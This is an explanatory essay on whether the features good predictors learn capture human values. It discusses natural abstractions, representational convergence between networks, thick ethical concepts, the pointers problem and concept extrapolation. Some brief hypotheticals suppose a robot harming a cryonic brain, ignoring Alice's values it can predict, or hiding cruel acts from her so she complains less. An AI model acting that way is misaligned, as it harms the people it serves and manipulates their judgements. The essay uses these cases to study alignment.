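3. An observer that predicts the world well therefore has the features it needs, and only has to learn their weights from behaviour.

The last step follows from the other two only if the observer can tell which of its many features a person's choices depend on.

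### Concepts that any good predictor can recover

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a well-known version of the first step. It starts from the observation that most details of a system make no difference far away. In a box of gas, for example, collisions soon scramble all information about the paths of individual molecules. After that, only a few quantities, such as the energy, the volume and the number of molecules, help predict what the gas will do. The hypothesis is that most physical systems have short summaries of this kind, that many different kinds of mind will learn the same ones, and that they are the concepts people use every day.

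In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when two agents must share a concept. The agents make the same predictions about what they will observe, but may explain the observations with different hidden variables. The theorem applies to a hidden variable that meets two conditions, which they call a natural latent. The first condition, "mediation", is that the parts of the observations are independent of each other once the variable is known. The second, "redundancy", is that each part alone is enough to work out the variable.

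Suppose one camera photographs Alice's table and another photographs the floor. If the vase is whole, it stands on the table and the floor is clear. If it is broken, the table is empty and pieces lie on the floor. Either photograph shows whether the vase is broken. Once we know this, a scratch on the table doesn't help us predict what the floor looks like. "Broken" is therefore a natural latent for this pair of photographs.

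Suppose an observer has completely alien concepts that also explain the whole connection between the two photographs, so the photographs are independent given those concepts. If the concepts left an even chance that the vase was broken, the observer would expect to see a whole vase on the table and its pieces on the floor a quarter of the time. This never happens, so the alien concepts must settle whether the vase is broken. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee, and show that both results hold approximately when their conditions hold approximately.

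Natural latents don't always exist, and the guarantee also depends on the agents agreeing on how to divide the observations into parts. If only one camera can see a chip in a mug, the chip fails the redundancy condition, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that another observer will have a concept for it. Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that the observer could compute "broken" from its own concepts. An observer that just stored the photograph of the table could do this without having a separate variable for broken vases.

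*Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research programme, formally proves several of the programme's results but criticises its progress and its relevance to alignment. No theorem can show that everyday concepts meet the conditions these proofs assume, so the evidence has to come from minds that learned about the world independently.

### Networks that learn alike

Neural networks provide most of that evidence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Each network represents an input as a long list of numbers. The lists from two networks may have different lengths, and their entries have different meanings, so the paper checks whether inputs with similar lists in one network also have similar lists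 in the other.

They used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed closest to it, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model placed closest. The score is the share of neighbours the two sets have in common, averaged over all pairs. Two models with identical neighbourhoods would score 1, and two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

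Better language models had more neighbours in common with vision models, and the scores rose to about 0.16. That is 16 times what chance would give, but the models still agreed on fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with each other and found that those that succeeded at more tasks had more similar representations.

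They suggest that convergence happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, because larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and because networks favour simple solutions. They also show mathematically how a network that learns which observations occur together could reach the same result from pictures or text. Up to a constant, the similarity it learns between observations a and b is

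similarity(a, b) = ln(P(a | b) / P(a))

If flowers appear in 10% of all scenes but in 40% of scenes with a vase, the similarity of flowers and vases is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If every picture matched exactly one caption and every caption exactly one picture, these frequencies would be the same in pictures and captions, and so would the similarities.

Real captions leave out details. "A vase on a table" fits both a clean vase and a dusty one, so a language model can't use such captions to learn when vases get dusty. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and report that more detailed captions made the representations of vision and language models more similar.

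*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes other theorems that predict convergence for several training methods, provided that the data come from a suitable process and training reaches its optimum. It also says that how closely artificial networks match brains is controversial.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

Similarity scores between networks can rise for reasons unrelated to a shared model of reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that, under some measures, networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers look more alike by chance. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of another, which favours networks with more layers because they offer more pairs to choose from.

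To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions. They then found a threshold τ that shuffled data rarely exceed, and rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

With a threshold of 0.2, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.5. Gröger and colleagues applied this adjustment to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 with one measure that compares the overall layout of two representations. It stayed near 0.85 with the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that networks increasingly match in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

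Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even this agreement is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of any one picture are about 1% of the total, so they may be only loosely related to that picture. When the team enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the fall. When the team instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection at every size, the agreement between vision and language stayed about the same.

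With millions of pictures to choose from, a vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption with one about the same model of car. Both matches are reasonable. More detailed captions reduced the gap between the two kinds of model, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words, so information missing from the captions can't fully explain the gap. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer became more similar to vision models as their results on reasoning and knowledge tests improved.

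In Alice's house, two capable systems would probably both separate mugs from vases. They might still disagree about which mugs belong together, since one could group them by shape and the other by what people write about mugs. Alice sets the chipped mug from her grandmother apart from the rest, so her grouping might not match either system's.

Some agreement may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models and reports a similarity of 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards. It also finds that untrained models were more alike than trained ones. Shuffling wouldn't necessarily remove this effect, because untrained networks with similar designs can process the same inputs in similar ways. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes small networks that recognised handwritten digits almost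 equally well but kept different representations, depending on the order of their earlier training. Longer training didn't remove the difference. This is weaker evidence against convergence in large models, since Huh and colleagues would expect an easy task to have many good solutions.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging to. This evidence is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' results if networks converge on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

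### Shared human data

These networks learned from photographs people took and text people wrote. People photograph weddings and vases far more often than the undersides of tables, and they write captions about what interests them. The networks might therefore have converged on human habits of attention. Comparing vision models with language models doesn't rule this out, because both learned from things people chose to record. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, which could also make the systems' representations more human.

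*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports shared structure even between models trained on very different datasets, but it leaves open how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared structure in the world.

Scientific data offer a better test, because the arrangement of atoms doesn't depend on what people like to photograph. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some work from the positions of atoms, others from protein sequences or chemical formulas written as text. Better models had more similar representations. Scientists still chose which substances to study and how to describe them, but an interest in weddings and vases is unlikely to explain this result. The similarity is good evidence that some features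 are facts about the world. However, these are features of matter, and Alice's preferences are mostly about things like mugs, vases and being on time.

A household robot would need models that predict the effects of actions, and there is less evidence about these. Huh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that robotics had not yet seen the same convergence, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored.

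The objection about human data matters more for Shah's question than for Alice's robot. The robot can use the concept of a vase even if it learned it from human photographs and captions. But in that case the concept might reflect a fact about people, and a system that learned from other data might not have it. The first step of the argument therefore holds for physical structure and probably for many everyday categories, but the evidence doesn't show that it holds for every distinction people care about.

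### Learning values from human-like similarities

The second step is that people's preferences are about the features good predictors share. Wentworth thinks this is likely for the things people care about, such as trees and other people, but is less sure that human values themselves form a natural concept. In related work, researchers have tested whether a system learns more easily from people if it judges similarity as they do.

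Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, illustrate the idea with a 16th-century alchemist who watches a modern chemist at work. Both know the same materials, but the alchemist would learn little because the two understand those materials so differently.

In their mathematical model, a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to a cup than to a plate?" The learner would answer a proportion ε of these questions differently. Compared with a learner who always agrees with the teacher, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of at least

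1 / (1 − H(ε)), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

| Share of questions on which they disagree | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 |
| 25% | 5.3 |
| 50% | No number is enough |
| 90% | 1.9 |

A learner that disagrees 90% of the time does as well as one that disagrees 10% of the time, because it can reverse every answer. The model therefore predicts that both very human-like and very unusual representations help a system learn from a few examples, while those in between do worst.

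Sucholutsky and Griffiths found this pattern in 491 vision models, which they compared with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from people. The pattern remained after they allowed for the models' original accuracy. Human-like representations helped but were not necessary, at least for learning new categories of pictures.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied values rather than pictures. They had people rate 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, on morality and nine other qualities. Other people rated how similar the actions were. A learning program then chose actions and received noisy versions of the first group's ratings as its reward. It predicted the ratings of actions it hadn't tried using similarities from one of several language models.

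In the simplest case, with one known action, the prediction is

predicted rating = similarity × known rating

with ratings measured from the average. Suppose the program learns that stealing the quarter rates 40 points below average. If it gives refusing to pay a taxi driver a similarity of 0.8 to stealing, it predicts a rating 32 points below average and can avoid the action without trying it. With a similarity of 0.1, it predicts only 4 points below and may have to find out the hard way.

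After practising on 25 actions, the program chose among the other 25 without further feedback. It generally did better when the similarities it used were more human-like. The correlation between human-likeness and reward was 0.63 for morality, 0.35 for fairness and 0.23 for enjoyability. There was no significant benefit for ratings of how difficult the actions were.

As a check, Wynn and colleagues also supplied similarities based only on the length of each description. The program took about 18 immoral actions in 1,000 choices among the new actions when it used people's own similarity judgements, and 438 when it used the length-based similarities. But human-like similarities are not better for every task. When the reward was the length of the description, the length-based similarities gave better results during practice.

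A less encouraging explanation of these results is that people may have judged two actions to be similar partly because both seemed wrong. The similarity judgments would then already have contained some of the values that the program had to learn. This would fit the strong result for morality and the lack of benefit for difficulty. The same judgments also helped with nine qualities, but several of these, such as morality, integrity and honesty, overlap.

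The effect was much weaker when Wynn and colleagues had nine large language models choose the actions directly. The correlation with reward was only 0.1, though still statistically significant. Most of these models averaged less than one immoral action per run, so better representations could hardly improve their results. Wynn and colleagues think this is because the models had already been trained extensively on human preferences.

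The features that all good predictors share also differ from human-like features. Wynn and colleagues compared similarities from 20 language models with people's, and the closest match had a correlation of 0.40. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a survey, notes that improving a model's performance doesn't guarantee a closer match to people. It also describes a study in which most vision models matched people poorly, but a learned linear transformation, which reweights and mixes the numbers in a representation, could improve the match. This suggests that the representations already contained much of the information but weighted it differently from people. The second step is therefore plausible for many physical things, such as broken vases, but these experiments don't establish it for people's preferences in general.

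### Having a feature and finding it

Suppose the first two steps are true, and Alice's robot has a representation of 1,000 numbers from which it could calculate everything she cares about. The robot still has to work out from her behaviour which of these numbers matter. Twelve choices provide at most 12 equations for 1,000 weights. Abbeel and Ng's worst-case formula requires about 4,060 demonstrations for four features and 2.1 million for 1,000.

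When behaviour doesn't determine the weights, the robot has to rely on a prior. Suppose it knows that lateness has a weight of −1, and that four other features each rise by one unit when Alice walks round the vase. These features measure how safe the vase is, how much carpet she crosses, how close she is to the window and how far she is from the sofa. To explain why she takes the detour on 73% of trips, their weights must add up to 2. A Gaussian prior favours small weights, so the best fit gives each feature a weight of ½.

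This fits Alice's behaviour perfectly. But if somebody takes the vase away, the robot still adds 1.5 to the value of the detour for the carpet, window and sofa. After subtracting 1 for lateness, it predicts that she will take the detour on 62% of trips, when she actually takes it on 27%. The robot makes this error even though its representation includes the feature it needed.

The result also depends on the scale of each number. If the carpet number rises by ten units instead of one, a much smaller weight on it explains the same behaviour, and under the Gaussian prior, the carpet accounts for 97% of the detour's inferred appeal. In a representation trained to predict camera images, the largest numbers may describe lighting and viewpoint, because these affect much of the picture. A chip in a mug changes very little of the picture, even if Alice cares a lot about the mug.

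A feature may also exist only as a combination of other measurements, and a network can fail to learn that combination, as in Tien and colleagues' scratching task.

So the third step doesn't follow, even if the other two are true. A good representation can still make features much easier to teach. If Alice labels a few pictures of broken and unbroken vases, the robot can look for a combination of its numbers that separates the two groups. Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this kind of learning with as few as one labelled picture per category. The robot can learn from Alice's labels which distinction she means, whereas her detour gives it only one fact about everything that differs between the two routes. The problem of connecting a preference to the right part of another mind's model of the world is called the pointers problem, and it would remain even if both minds had the same features.

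## The case that features depend on human values

To work out that Alice's chipped mug belongs on the shelf and not in the bin, a robot needs information about what Alice cares about. A camera can record the chip, and a good model of the world can predict what will happen if somebody drops the mug, but neither is enough for the robot to sort the mug as Alice does. A category is value-laden if nobody could apply it reliably without information about what people care about.

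Human values might affect a list of features in three ways, and the arguments for each differ in strength. Values might determine which measurements are worth including, or where a category ends, such as how much damage makes a mug broken. They might also be so much a part of a concept, such as cruelty, that nobody could apply it without understanding why people care about it.

### Important side effects

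Suppose someone asks an AI system to cure a patient's cancer without important side effects. One treatment raises the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, and the patient notices nothing. Another raises serotonin by 5%, and the patient's emotional state changes significantly. Most people would call only the serotonin change important, although both are 5% changes in blood chemistry.

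The system might correctly predict both changes and all their consequences and still have no reason to treat the two changes differently. Roughly, a change is important if it makes the outcome better or worse by the standards of the people concerned. A reward function can depend on any variables, so knowing how the variables behave doesn't show which ones matter to a particular person's reward function.

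People easily underestimate how much information is missing here because they already have it, so the word "important" seems simple to them. If a system tracks 1,000 variables, and each one either matters or doesn't, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of the variables that matter. Identifying the right list can take up to 1,000 yes-or-no answers. "Leave all 1,000 alone" is a much shorter instruction because it doesn't have to specify which variables matter, and it still protects all the ones that do.

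It may therefore be easier to have an AI system keep all side effects small, and check any that remain with a person, than to have it avoid only the bad ones. However, a penalty on every change also discourages good changes. For example, a successful cancer treatment changes many things, including everything the patient does in the years it adds.

### Including every feature

An engineer might reply that nobody has to decide in advance what matters. The system can include both hormones and every other measurement, then learn from the patient's choices that serotonin has a large weight and thyroid-stimulating hormone has a weight close to zero.

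The engineer is right that hormone levels are facts, which any good biologist could measure whatever the biologist's values. But finding out what matters to the patient now means estimating 1,000 unknown weights, so many reward functions can again fit the same behaviour. If every drug she has accepted or refused changed both hormones by the same amount, we can't tell from her choices which of the two matters to her.

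The phrase "every feature" is also unclear. A list of every measurement is not enough, because people often care about combinations. For example, a drug and a glass of wine may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. No weighted sum of "took the drug" and "drank the wine" can represent this, because each must have a weight of 0 to be harmless alone, which makes the sum 0 for both together.

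If the list of features included every combination of measurements, it would no longer narrow anything down. Ten yes-or-no measurements describe 1,024 possible states, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to divide these states into two groups, a number with 309 digits. Each division is a possible feature, so the list would have to include all of them.

An observer with a very long list therefore needs a prior that favours some features over others. A prior that favours features with simple definitions in physics and chemistry leads to mistakes wherever people care about something that is complicated in those terms, even though it seems neutral. A prior that favours features people care about already contains information about their values. An observer that leaves this information out of both the list and the prior has to get more of it from people later.

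### Where a category ends

When the boundary of a category depends on human values, giving the category the right weight is not enough. Suppose a robot's reward function includes −1,000 for every person it harms, and the robot learned to recognise persons from examples of ordinary people, animals and objects. It then finds a human brain in cryonic suspension, preserved at a very low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive its owner. By many natural measures, the cold, motionless brain is more like a rock than a living person. If the learned category excludes the brain, the robot multiplies −1,000 by 0 and assigns no penalty for harming a person when it switches off the freezer.

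More examples of the usual kind wouldn't have prevented this, because they don't raise questions such as whether the tissue still holds the person's memories or how likely revival is. Those two questions are empirical, but whether a small chance of revival is enough to make the brain a person depends on why people think it is wrong to harm persons, which the robot didn't need to know to tell Alice from her sofa.

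People can agree on all the physical facts about the brain and still disagree about whether it is a person, which supports the view that this boundary depends on values. This disagreement also makes it harder to say that the robot has made a mistake. Some people think we should presume that a suspended brain is a person until shown otherwise, but this is a moral position, and others regard the brain as part of a corpse. Similarly, people who agree on the biology of what vodka does to the liver may still disagree about whether it is a poison.

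Most cases a household robot meets are easier. A vase is usually either whole or in pieces, and an observer can tell which without knowing anything about Alice. Values matter more in borderline cases, such as a chipped mug that a restaurant may throw out as broken but Alice drinks from every morning. A robot that only washes dishes will meet few such cases, but a system that can develop new drugs or preserve brains may create many that nobody has had to classify before.

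### Whether an outsider could learn to apply "cruel"

Some philosophers think that values also determine which cases are typical, at least for concepts such as cruelty, generosity and tact. These concepts are called "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. "Good" and "wrong" are "thin" because they evaluate an act without describing much of what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the term "thick concept" to a 1985 book by Bernard Williams.

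A natural way to analyse a thick concept is to split it into a description and an attitude. "Cruel" would then pick out acts with certain factual properties and add disapproval of them. If this works, a robot could use the factual part as a feature and learn the disapproval as a weight. John McDowell argued in 1981 that it doesn't always work. Simplified and applied to cruelty, his disentangling argument runs as follows:

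1. If "cruel" can be split in this way, its factual part picks out exactly the acts that people call cruel.
2. An outsider who had learned only the factual part could then predict which new acts people would call cruel, without trying to understand why they object to cruelty.
3. No outsider could do this.
4. Therefore "cruel" can't be split in this way.

The argument depends mainly on its third step, which is supported by examples. Väyrynen quotes several from Margaret Little in *Shapelessness in Context*. It can be cruel to kick a dog, but also to tease somebody who is easily hurt, or to forget a person when sending out party invitations. A spinal tap, in which a doctor inserts a needle into the patient's lower back, is painful but not cruel.

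Suppose an outsider starts with the rule that an act is cruel if it causes pain. This rule wrongly counts a spinal tap as cruel. Restricting it to pain that doesn't benefit the sufferer excludes the spinal tap, but still includes beating someone fairly in a chess final. Adding "without good reason" helps, but the outsider then has to know which reasons people consider good.

Context can also reverse a judgement. In an example from Simon Kirchin, refusing to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it may be cruel. Refusing may be kind if the chocolate would harm her teeth, but sharing may be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings. No fixed weight on sharing chocolate can produce all three judgements.

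McDowell accepted that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some factual way, a relation that philosophers call supervenience. If a table described every possible act in complete physical detail and recorded whether it was cruel, acts with identical descriptions would therefore be marked the same way. But the acts marked "cruel" might still have nothing in common that somebody could state without using evaluative terms. The shapelessness thesis is the claim that they don't. As Väyrynen defines it, the thesis rules out even a common factual property that isn't part of the word's meaning and that people would have to discover, as they discovered that water is H₂O.

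R. M. Hare replied that a hard-bitten person who doesn't value kindness could still predict what other people will call kind, because new examples resemble old ones. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, objects that Hare assumes what he has to prove, since McDowell's supporters think the resemblance is itself evaluative. Hare's example also misses McDowell's point. McDowell agreed that an outsider need not share people's admiration for kindness, but he was describing an outsider who doesn't even try to make sense of it.

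Williams thought an observer could learn to apply such a concept by grasping its point in imagination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* describes an anthropologist who studies how a community uses the word "chaste" without accepting the community's sexual morality. Blomberg complains that nobody has clearly explained how grasping a value in imagination differs from sharing it.

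An AI system that has only physical descriptions of past acts resembles McDowell's outsider, but one that also models what people fear, resent and hope for is closer to the anthropologist. So even if McDowell's argument is sound, it gives no reason to think that the second kind of system would fail to learn what "cruel" applies to.

### Patterns without definitions

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith criticised shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They point out that moral judgement depends heavily on factual information. We may think an act wrong because it breaks a promise, change our minds on learning that it saved a life, and change them back on learning that many more people died as a result. They also argue that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and apply them to new cases, which would be hard to explain if the examples had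 no factual pattern in common.

Defenders of shapelessness can answer that learners pick up an evaluative pattern. Blomberg also mentions Jonathan Dancy's reply that neural networks that learn to classify examples without an explicit rule show that a natural creature could master a shapeless concept.

A neural network that classified acts as people do wouldn't settle the dispute, because both sides could cite it as evidence. Critics of shapelessness could point out that it takes factual descriptions as inputs, so some function leads from facts to verdicts. Defenders could reply that this function might have millions of parameters and no shorter summary, whereas the critics were looking for a simple similarity. For an observer who wants to infer preferences, the more practical question is how many examples it takes to learn the function. Simon Blackburn, whose view Blomberg describes, expects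 most thick concepts to have a factual pattern, because concepts with one are easier to teach. His examples include "cruel" and "courageous", but not "funny" or "gross".

Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness has much to do with values. The main evidence for it is that "cruel" seems to go beyond any description that avoids the word. But the same is true of "painful", and attempts to define "horse" or "red" in other terms have also run into difficulties. Biologists' terms for body structures are another example. A structure may develop normally without a particular gene because other genes do the same job, so there may be no list of molecular conditions that matches the term. Since none of these words is evaluative, Väyrynen concludes that the phenomenon has a more general explanation.

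A machine might learn the concept of cruelty without a definition, just as vision models recognise horses without a definition of "horse". But this doesn't show that "cruel" is free of values. We explain why a spinal tap isn't cruel by mentioning that the doctor is trying to help and that the patient agreed to it, whereas we can explain why a cow isn't a horse without mentioning what is good for anyone.

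Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, defends a version of McDowell's view but argues that the outsider's failure proves less than many philosophers have thought. Her example is "tactful". She considers several ways to split it into a factual part and plain goodness, including these three:

| Proposed meaning of "tactful" | Could an outsider learn what it applies to? |
|---|---|
| The act has a factual property T, which makes any act good | Yes |
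| The act has T and is good because of it, but no set of rules captures when T makes an act good | No |
| The act is good because of properties of a certain kind, such as concern for others' feelings, but the meaning doesn't specify which ones | Possibly, but it is very unlikely |

The outsider's failure rules out only the first proposal. The third, which Roberts takes from Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, resembles what an engineer might do in practice. The engineer would restrict the feature to acts that affect people's feelings, then ask people to judge which of those acts are tactful.

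Roberts thinks outsiders fail because there may be no factual pattern for them to find. It can be tactful to slip away from a conversation, but also to stay and draw attention to oneself. Interrupting is usually impolite, but it can be tactful if it stops the speaker from making an embarrassing mistake. These examples support the weaker claim that a learner who relies on physical similarity alone will often go wrong. Roberts doesn't claim that they prove shapelessness, and says there is no conclusive argument on either side.

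### When the thing someone values doesn't exist

So far, we have assumed that the observer and the person describe the world in terms of the same acts and objects. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that this can't be taken for granted, because people's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world, which they infer rather than observe directly. For example, Alice sees a smile, infers that her friend is happy, and values that happiness.

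In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI system shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks which world is better. In one world, a genocide is taking place but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. In a few other worlds, the pictures include news reports about mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The system could conclude that people want to keep genocides out of the news.

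One remedy is for the system to pursue what people actually value rather than their impression of it. This assumes that the thing they value exists. Wentworth asks what a system should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

Suppose Alice leaves the hall light on every night because she believes that her grandmother's ghost dislikes the dark. A contented ghost is worth 10 to her, and the electricity costs her 1. She thinks the ghost will be content with probability 0.9 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. Leaving it on is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and turning it off is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2.

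When Alice was wrong about the risk to her vase, a robot could replace her probability with the true one, but here there is no true probability to use. If the robot decides that no ghost is ever content, it will turn off the light to save electricity. If it adopts Alice's model, it will leave the light on but also make predictions about ghosts that never come true. It might instead decide that what she really values is her grandmother's memory, and keep the light on for that reason or put up a photograph. Her behaviour doesn't show which of these is right.

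Wentworth describes this as a dilemma. A system that uses the person's model may predict the world badly, but a better model may not define the variables the person cares about. Even a perfect record of behaviour wouldn't resolve the dilemma, because behaviour depends only on what the person believes about these variables, and her actions may not affect some of them, such as the happiness of people she will never meet.

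The dilemma doesn't arise for everything people value. Wentworth expects that even an alien with very different concepts could recognise trees, because examining one tree helps it predict what others are like. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, many everyday concepts are like this. Some concepts fall between trees and ghosts, in that they are useful but better science may replace them. Suppose Alice wants her brother's depression to lift, and researchers later find that "depression" covers two conditions with different causes. Her wish still makes sense, but somebody has to work out what it now refers to.

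### Extending a concept to a new model

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't separate wants from mistakes, has worked on this task under the name "concept extrapolation". In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes how goals can lose their meaning when the features behind them break down, which he calls "model splintering". Concept extrapolation means trying to carry the old concept over into the new model.

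Sometimes there is only one sensible way to extend a concept to a new situation. A car is still a car after someone repaints it. Other concepts have several successors. Armstrong's example is temperature, which originally meant how hot or cold things feel. One successor is the physicist's temperature, which relates energy to entropy, and another is the sensation that neuroscientists study. Suppose Alice uses "warm" for both the air and the feeling, and then somebody invents a drug that makes people feel warm. If she asks a robot for a warm bedroom, it could now heat the air or give her the drug.

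Armstrong also describes a simple test with pictures of people. At first, every picture of a smiling person has the word "happy" written on it and every other picture has the word "sad", so a system can get its reward right by looking at either the face or the word. Then the system gains the ability to change the words. Armstrong proposes that the system should detect that the face and the word no longer always match, and generate several candidates for what the reward could mean. A person could then choose between them.

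Deciding which candidates to consider is harder than this example suggests. In another test, each picture shows either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but any part of any curve would also be enough to classify the pictures, so there are hundreds of possible features. Armstrong says that new, unlabelled pictures can help. If some show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the upper and lower digits. If some show digits with mismatched left and right halves, other features become relevant. So we can learn from facts about the world which features vary independently, but not which of them the reward was supposed to be about.

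Armstrong is hopeful that this part will be manageable. A system that learns from videos of happy people might conclude that its goal is to produce more such videos, because that fits the data perfectly. He believes "make actual people happy" would still be one of the easier alternatives to find, much easier than a goal about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He says he hasn't proved this.

Armstrong also doubts that there is a true essence of human value for a system to discover. His example is the sentence "all men are created equal", which later generations extended to votes for women, although its writers hadn't intended this. He considers the extrapolation successful, and few people today would disagree. But this is a moral judgement about the result, and a system that extrapolated only what the writers meant would have reached a different one.

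### Values as facts about people

The best reply to these arguments is that people's values are facts about the world. Chemistry can't show that a change in serotonin matters more than a change in thyroid-stimulating hormone, but patients will say so if asked. An observer can study what people call cruel, which mugs they keep and whether they think a frozen brain is a person. On this view, a value-laden feature is just one that requires data about people.

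This reply applies even to a word like "tidy". A robot might define a tidy room as one where everything is in its usual place. It would then put the half-finished jigsaw on Alice's table back in the box and undo a week of her work. To avoid this mistake, the robot has to know that Alice is still working on the puzzle and would be upset to lose her progress. Both are facts about Alice, and the robot can know them without loving tidiness or jigsaws itself.

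Text written by people also contains much of this information. Most of the large language models that Wynn and colleagues tested rarely chose immoral actions. This result shows that a system can learn many moral features without anyone writing down a definition. It doesn't show that these features are facts an alien would discover, because the models had learned from people's descriptions and preferences.

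The reply therefore implies that a feature such as "important side effect" can be like both a fact and a value, because it depends on human values and there are facts about what those values are. A system that had never encountered people would have no reason to form the category, but one that had studied them closely would need it to predict what they say and do.

However, predicting a judgement is different from endorsing it. Hare's hard-bitten person can predict what others will call kind and still not care about kindness. Similarly, a robot might know exactly which acts Alice would call cruel and give that feature a weight of 0. With better features, a robot can learn what Alice's preferences are about, but it won't necessarily act on them.

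A prediction of Alice's judgement can also be the wrong target even if the robot gives it the right weight. If the feature is "Alice calls this cruel", the robot can make her say it less often by keeping her from finding out about cruel acts. The robot could instead predict what Alice would say if she knew everything relevant. Its designers would then have to decide what counts as relevant, and whether to include arguments that might change her mind. If different decisions lead to different answers, her present judgements may not show which answer to use.

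Väyrynen notes that competent speakers can also be wrong about what an evaluative term applies to. Suppose everyone in a town uses "cruel" for kicking dogs but not for beating servants. A system that predicts their judgements perfectly will classify beating servants as not cruel. If the townspeople later decide that they were wrong all along, the system had the wrong feature by their later standards, even though it predicted their earlier usage correctly.

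In other cases, people may not yet have a judgement to predict. Someone who has never thought about cryonics might give one answer after hearing about the patient's family and another after hearing about the cost of the freezer. An observer could predict both answers without learning whether the respondent regards the brain as a person, because the respondent may not have a view until they have thought about it.

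### Whether environment models are free of values

Shah thought that dynamics, unlike features, were clearly independent of values. In the simplest sense this is right. If squeezing past the vase breaks it half the time, that is true however much Alice cares about the vase.

But a transition function gives probabilities for states, and somebody has to decide how to describe those states. Suppose that squeezing past shatters the vase 20% of the time and chips it 30% of the time. The probability of breaking it is 50% if a chip counts as a break and 20% if it doesn't. Both figures are correct for the definition they use. Values affect which definition is chosen, but they don't affect the probability once the definition is fixed.

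A model of a real house has to leave something out, and values also affect which errors are acceptable. Suppose a robot has room for only one of two models. The first is wrong by 10 percentage points about whether the robot will break the vase, and exactly right about how the curtains will hang after it passes. The second is exactly right about the vase and wrong by 40 percentage points about the curtains. Squared error, a common measure of accuracy, favours the first model, at 0.01 compared with 0.16. But breaking the vase lowers Alice's reward by 4, and she doesn't care how the curtains hang. The first model's estimate of her expected reward is therefore off by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, while the second's is exact. For a neighbour who cares only about curtains, the first model would be better.

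A simulation of a human brain raises the same problem on a larger scale. The brain is almost certainly chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until they change the outcome, so no simulation can reproduce exactly what the biological brain would have done. People would accept some differences, such as a slightly different choice of words, but not epilepsy or psychosis. A simulation is therefore "adequate" if its errors don't make the result much worse, and judging this requires knowing what would make it worse.

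As with side effects, a broader standard can avoid some of the difficulty. Engineers could choose a wide range of brain properties and require the simulation to preserve the average behaviour of each. A wide enough range will detect psychosis, along with many changes that nobody minds. The simulation would have to be more accurate than people care about, but its designers wouldn't need a complete account of what people value in a mind.

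Shah's contrast still holds in a weaker form. As a robot's model of the house improves, its errors about vases and curtains both shrink, so it matters less which of them Alice cares about. But a better model doesn't determine whether a chipped vase counts as broken. And even a very good model of a chaotic system, such as a brain, will have some error, so somebody still has to decide which errors are acceptable.
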